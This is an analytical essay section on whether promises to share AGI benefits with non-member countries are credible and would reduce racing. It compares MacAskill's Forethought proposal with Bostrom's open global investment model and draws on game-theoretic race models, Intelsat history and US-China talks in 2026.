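### Could outsiders rely on the promise?

Whether a country is in good standing is a major decision, which requires two thirds of the vote, and the founders have just enough votes to decide it themselves. MacAskill doesn't say what happens if neither side reaches two thirds. If countries start in good standing, the US would normally need allied votes to remove one. If each country has to be voted into good standing, the US could use its 52% to keep any of them out indefinitely.

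The kill switches and the divided encryption key would not help non-members either, because only founders would hold them. MacAskill does not name a court where a non-member could appeal if it lost its benefits. Members could also reduce the benefits when they negotiate permanent terms, by which time AGI might exist and non-members would have spent years not building it.

Some of the promises are easier to believe than others. Members would make money by selling access to models and trading in AI products, so they would probably keep doing both. The profit share is less secure, because members could save $100 billion a year by ending it if annual profits were $1 trillion. The promise about sovereignty is probably worth the most to a country like China. It is also the hardest to enforce, because a government might discover a breach only after it had become too weak to respond.

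The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that American property law may be a safer basis for such promises than an international agreement. He wrote before MacAskill published the guarantees, but his argument applies to them.

His closest precedent is the Manhattan Project. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943 and the Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire of 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to cooperate on atomic energy. Their cooperation was to continue after the war, for military and commercial purposes, unless both sides agreed to end it. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut the allies off from the technology they had helped to develop, and Britain had to recreate it at great expense. A rival has even less reason to trust the US than Britain, its closest ally, did.

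These were agreements between leaders, and Bostrom accepts that a treaty ratified by the Senate gives more assurance. But under the last-in-time rule, Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute, and the other parties then have no remedy in American courts. Some treaties also have no domestic effect until Congress passes laws to carry them out, which it may decline to do. Bostrom's example of a broken treaty is the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. The US army seized the land in 1876–77, after gold was discovered there.

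Congress can't override the Constitution in the same way. The Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders in American companies can sue to enforce it. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions, such as a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court let the government cancel clauses that promised payment in gold, and the loss of property by Japanese Americans during their internment in the Second World War. He takes the rarity of such cases, and the controversy over them, as evidence that the protection is usually strong.

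This is a good argument about money, but it doesn't cover the rest of the bargain. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million for an illegal taking, but they have refused the money because they want the land. A court could compensate a country for lost profits, but it could hardly give back lost sovereignty. The argument is a reason to promise countries MacAskill's "equity" rather than his "fraction of the profits", since a court would more readily treat a share as property than it would a payment that depends on good behaviour.

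### Buying shares instead

Bostrom's alternative is to leave AGI to companies and let people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. He calls this open global investment and regards the present situation as a rough version of it. There could be one leading company or several. The host government, probably the US, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

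A rival state could buy perhaps up to 20% of a company. On profits of $1 trillion a year, that stake would earn $200 billion before tax, about twenty times China's payment under Forethought's offer, but China would have to buy the shares. China might also get very little control. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, three classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and would allow the classes with more votes to be restricted to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1% would have 91% of the votes, while a country holding 20% of the shares, all with one vote each, would have 1.8%.

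Foreign investors could also have physical protection. In Bostrom's scheme, several countries would hold cryptographic keys and send regular signals to the company's American data centres, which would stop working if too few signals arrived. If nine countries held keys and the centres needed at least four signals, six countries would have to withhold theirs to halt the centres. He doesn't reserve the keys for a founding group, so countries that MacAskill leaves out could hold some. He also expects rich and powerful Americans who own shares to resist a government seizure, because they would lose money too.

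Property rights give the weakest protection to the countries most likely to need it. In a national security crisis, the US government can freeze or seize foreign assets under emergency laws, although Bostrom notes that courts have often reviewed such measures. It can also block foreigners from buying large stakes or restrict their voting rights, so China would probably need special permission to buy its 20%. In these cases, property rights would depend on the same political goodwill that a treaty does.

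Taxation is another disadvantage for foreigners. By default, most of the tax on a company's profits goes to the country where it is incorporated, so the US would tax the profits before other countries received their share. Bostrom concedes that this gives them a reason to prefer an Intelsat for AGI, which is more likely to pay them profits free of American tax.

Poor countries would also do worse, because they have little money to invest. Bostrom replies that most realistic alternatives would give them even less. He compares the plan with a national American project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96. But the comparison leaves out Forethought's plan, under which Nigeria would get its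 $8 a person without investing anything. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could pay for shares for the poor.

One reader of the forum version, who had turned down an early invitation to invest in Anthropic, objected that the plan would legitimise enormous gains for founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answered that governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily, but that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who had followed the existing rules. Another reader pointed out that a Chinese company could not offer foreign investors the same legal protection. Bostrom agreed that this made a Chinese version less likely, but thought such a version would still be better than a closed one.

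He thinks shares and treaties can be combined. A company could begin under ordinary law, and governments could add a treaty when they were ready. Forethought's 10% could work similarly if the project issued it as shares that non-members owned outright. MacAskill would then have to give up part of his enforcement mechanism, because members could no longer stop payments to a country they decided had lost its good standing.

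## Would the promise reduce racing?

*AGI and World Government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, Forethought, 2026) predicts how excluded countries would react to an AGI project, and the case for sharing benefits with them rests on this prediction. If developers can align AI, the board of the first AGI project will decide what goals the AI has. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the project will soon have superintelligence and a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world completely. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Governments that expected this might steal the model weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project. Large benefits and a believable promise to respect their sovereignty are supposed to make restraint the better choice.

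MacAskill and Hadshar call this scenario speculative and say only that nobody can rule it out. But a coalition would weaken outsiders' position. MacAskill and Hadshar expect threats of war or a chip embargo to work less well against a coalition than against the US alone, because the coalition would have more military power and could control the whole chip supply chain. The promise would therefore have to reassure countries that had lost some of their other ways to protect themselves.

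### When restraint would pay

A simple inequality makes the prediction easier to test. It is an illustration and does not come from Forethought. An outsider races if

*pW* − *C* − *T* > *qB*

Here *p* is its chance of winning the race, *W* is the value of winning, *C* is the cost of racing and *T* is the trade it would lose. The chance that members keep their promise is *q*, and the value of the promised benefits is *B*.

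Suppose winning is worth 100, racing costs 3 and the profit share is worth 1, close to the 0.97% calculated earlier for China. With no offer and no penalty, racing is worthwhile if the outsider's chance of winning is above 3%. If the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the promise will be kept, the profit share raises this break-even point to 3.5%. Even if the outsider trusted the promise completely, the break-even point would rise only to 4%. A share this small would therefore deter only a country that was already almost indifferent between racing and not racing.

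| What the outsider weighs against winning | Racing pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| Cost of racing | 3% |
| Cost and a 1% profit share | 3.5% |
| Cost, profit share and lost trade worth 10 | 13.5% |
| The same, plus 5 points more risk of a catastrophe that costs it 200 | 23.5% |
| Cost, profit share, lost trade and a promise of sovereignty worth 30 | 28.5% |

The trade penalty discourages racing far more than the share does. A country with a 10% chance of winning would gain 7 by racing without the penalty but lose 3 with it. At a 20% chance, racing is worth 7 even with the penalty. Members would then have to offer a 14% share to match it, because the outsider counts on only half of what they promise.

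Sovereignty could be worth much more than money, but the result then depends heavily on whether the outsider trusts the promise. If the outsider thinks the promise has a 10% chance of being kept instead of 50%, the last figure in the table falls from 28.5% to 16.1%. This is awkward for MacAskill, who wants the project to be decisively ahead, because a bigger lead makes the promise easier to break as well as lowering the outsider's chance of winning.

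A shared risk of catastrophe gives an outside country a reason to hold back only to the extent that its own racing adds to the risk. If the leading project has a 20% chance of causing a disaster whatever anyone else does, the country doesn't escape that risk by staying out of the race. Its government must also take the danger seriously to be deterred by it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

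Most countries have almost no chance of winning, so they would not race even without an offer, but they might still attack or steal. Theft raises a country's chance of winning and lowers its costs, while an attack doesn't require any ability to build AGI. The profit share looks just as small next to the fear of domination, so the promise of sovereignty would have to be the main reason not to attack or steal too, especially for countries with nuclear weapons.

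### Enmity and safety

The inequality treats racing as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models how much safety competitors give up once they are racing.

In one model of an AI race, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, winning depends more on capability than on skipping precautions.

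Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to another team. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains about ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and its AI is now less safe in those, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). This is the equilibrium safety level unless it exceeds 1, in which case every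 team chooses complete safety.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with μ = 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 62% | 56% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every row, which supports the general idea behind Forethought's offer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. But a small share of the benefits barely lowers enmity. If a country would otherwise get nothing from a rival's success, a 1% share lowers its enmity from 1 to 0.99, and the chance of disaster in the first row falls from 50% to 49.5%. The country would have to value a rival's success half as much as its own for enmity to fall to 0.5.

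The model leaves out most of the offer's distinctive features. Every team has to race, so none can accept benefits for staying out. There is also no theft, attack or trade penalty. All teams have the same enmity towards each other and the same range of capabilities, whereas the US starts with a lead. The teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other over time.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A higher risk of disaster makes them more likely to slow down. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or slowing down can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In that range, a treaty might help even if it gave outsiders little, because it could change those expectations.

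Studies of AI races reach different conclusions about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating over time, but only if they can see it. This second result seems more relevant to Forethought's offer, which depends on continuing good behaviour, and it makes the lack of inspections for non-members a serious gap.

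### Why rivals might continue anyway

Bostrom doubts that even owning shares would make a rival stop its own AGI project. He thinks China might keep its project even if it had invested heavily in an American AGI company and was fairly confident that the US would respect its property. The US might still refuse to export its most capable AI, and a country that depended on the US for AI would be less secure. At best, he expects shared ownership to make rival projects less urgent or smaller. Forethought's offer would still allow smaller projects if they stayed below its limit on training.

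Bostrom can imagine rivals stepping back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe. He also says China might be more willing to close its projects for an intergovernmental one than for an American company, though he considers both possibilities remote.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the security motive as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. If ψ is above zero, a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. The formula doesn't include a profit share. Paid access to the project's models might count toward a country's capability, but members would keep the best models for themselves and could cut off access in a crisis.

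Merging Western AGI projects to reduce racing could also make it worse. Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider the effects of a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Pooling computing power could widen the American lead and give the US time to slow down later. But China might combine its own projects, try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan. And if the US had merged its projects to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

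Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect of merging very unclear. Their best guess is that it would intensify racing between the US and China and do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. They say they could be wrong about racing if China lacks the computing power to compete. They did not assess a merger that shared benefits with other countries, so MacAskill's offer could answer part of their objection.

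In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, with μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 have a 50% chance of disaster, as do two teams with an enmity of 1. So if the offer led five teams to merge into two but raised enmity from 0.4 to 1, the chance of disaster would stay the same.

A LessWrong reader of Forethought's design note compared the proposal to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The reader argued that the Baruch Plan failed because the race it was supposed to prevent had already started, and that the AGI race has started too. The proposals are also similar because under both, outsiders would have to stop first and trust the leader afterwards. Under the Baruch Plan, the US would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up its attempt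 to build one. But the Baruch Plan offered no share of profits and came when the Soviet Union could expect to catch up within years, so its failure doesn't show that a better offer to a weaker rival would fail.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives some support to the worry about timing. In the outcome where the firms slow down, two equally advanced firms pause only if their capabilities are not too far ahead of safety research, and otherwise they race. An offer made late in the race might therefore fail even if it would have worked earlier.

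### Did Intelsat prevent rivals?

Intelsat's open access and its payments to investors did not stop other countries from building their own systems. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small, but Forethought's own account suggests that Intelsat's policies had little to do with this. The Soviet Union was behind in the technology, and it had little reason to build an international network because most of its long-distance communication was domestic.

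Before joining, European governments also considered threatening to build a rival system. They gave up the idea because their technology wasn't good enough (in the inequality, *p* was too low), and then negotiated the best deal they could. The American launch monopoly was another obstacle, and the interim agreement ruled out separate regional systems.

The rule weakened as other countries became more capable. The permanent agreement still referred to a single global system but included a procedure for setting up separate ones. By the 1980s, regional systems such as Eutelsat and ArabSat were competing with Intelsat. Countries that already had access to a shared system, and often part of the profits, still wanted their own systems when they could build them.

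This is evidence against relying on benefits alone, but it isn't a close test of Forethought's claim. A country with a second satellite network did not threaten to dominate anyone, so Intelsat's members had little reason to punish it. They also didn't promise outsiders anything for not building a second network.

### China in 2026

Among countries outside the project, China's choice matters most, and its chance of winning the race is hard to estimate. It has far less computing power than the US, but its best models were only months behind in the summer of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

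*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives one formula for estimating the leader's chance of winning from the size of its lead. If both sides hold back, that chance is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the lead and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. The follower's chance is about 5% if the lead is three times σ, 12% if it is twice σ, and 27% if it equals σ. Nobody knows σ for AGI, so any of these could be a reasonable estimate of China's chance of winning, and theft of the model weights could raise that chance.

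The trade penalty is weaker against China than against most countries, because the US already restricts China's access to advanced chips and good standing wouldn't restore it. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept export controls out of the discussion when Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in September 2026. A wider embargo on AI-related trade could still hurt China badly, but it would also be expensive for the members.

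China publicly supports sharing the benefits of AI, but through its own organisation. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and said AI should bring "shared prosperity and common security", according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026). The organisation is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. At the launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that a handful of countries cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

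Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South, so China is now courting poorer countries much as the US did with Intelsat. China would be embarrassed to accept a small payment and no votes from an American-led project while courting those countries. Other outsiders may also value Forethought's offer less if China offers them something comparable, although the announcement doesn't commit China to sharing profits or its best models.

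The earlier example shows roughly how much China would need to trust the promise. Suppose China has already lost half of the trade at stake, so the penalty is worth 5 instead of 10, and that it values the profit share and sovereignty together at 31. With a 12% chance of winning, China would hold back if it thought the promise had at least a 13% chance of being kept. With a 27% chance of winning, it would hold back only if it put that chance at 61% or more. These values are invented, but they show that China's trust in the promise would matter much more than the size of its profit share.

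So far, talks between the two governments have done little to build that kind of trust. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account of the meeting cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

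In November, Bessent said that the two sides had established the dialogue and were setting up the direct channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A working channel could give each side some experience of the other keeping its word. Neither side would learn from it how capable the other's models were, and the announced terms don't require anyone to slow down.
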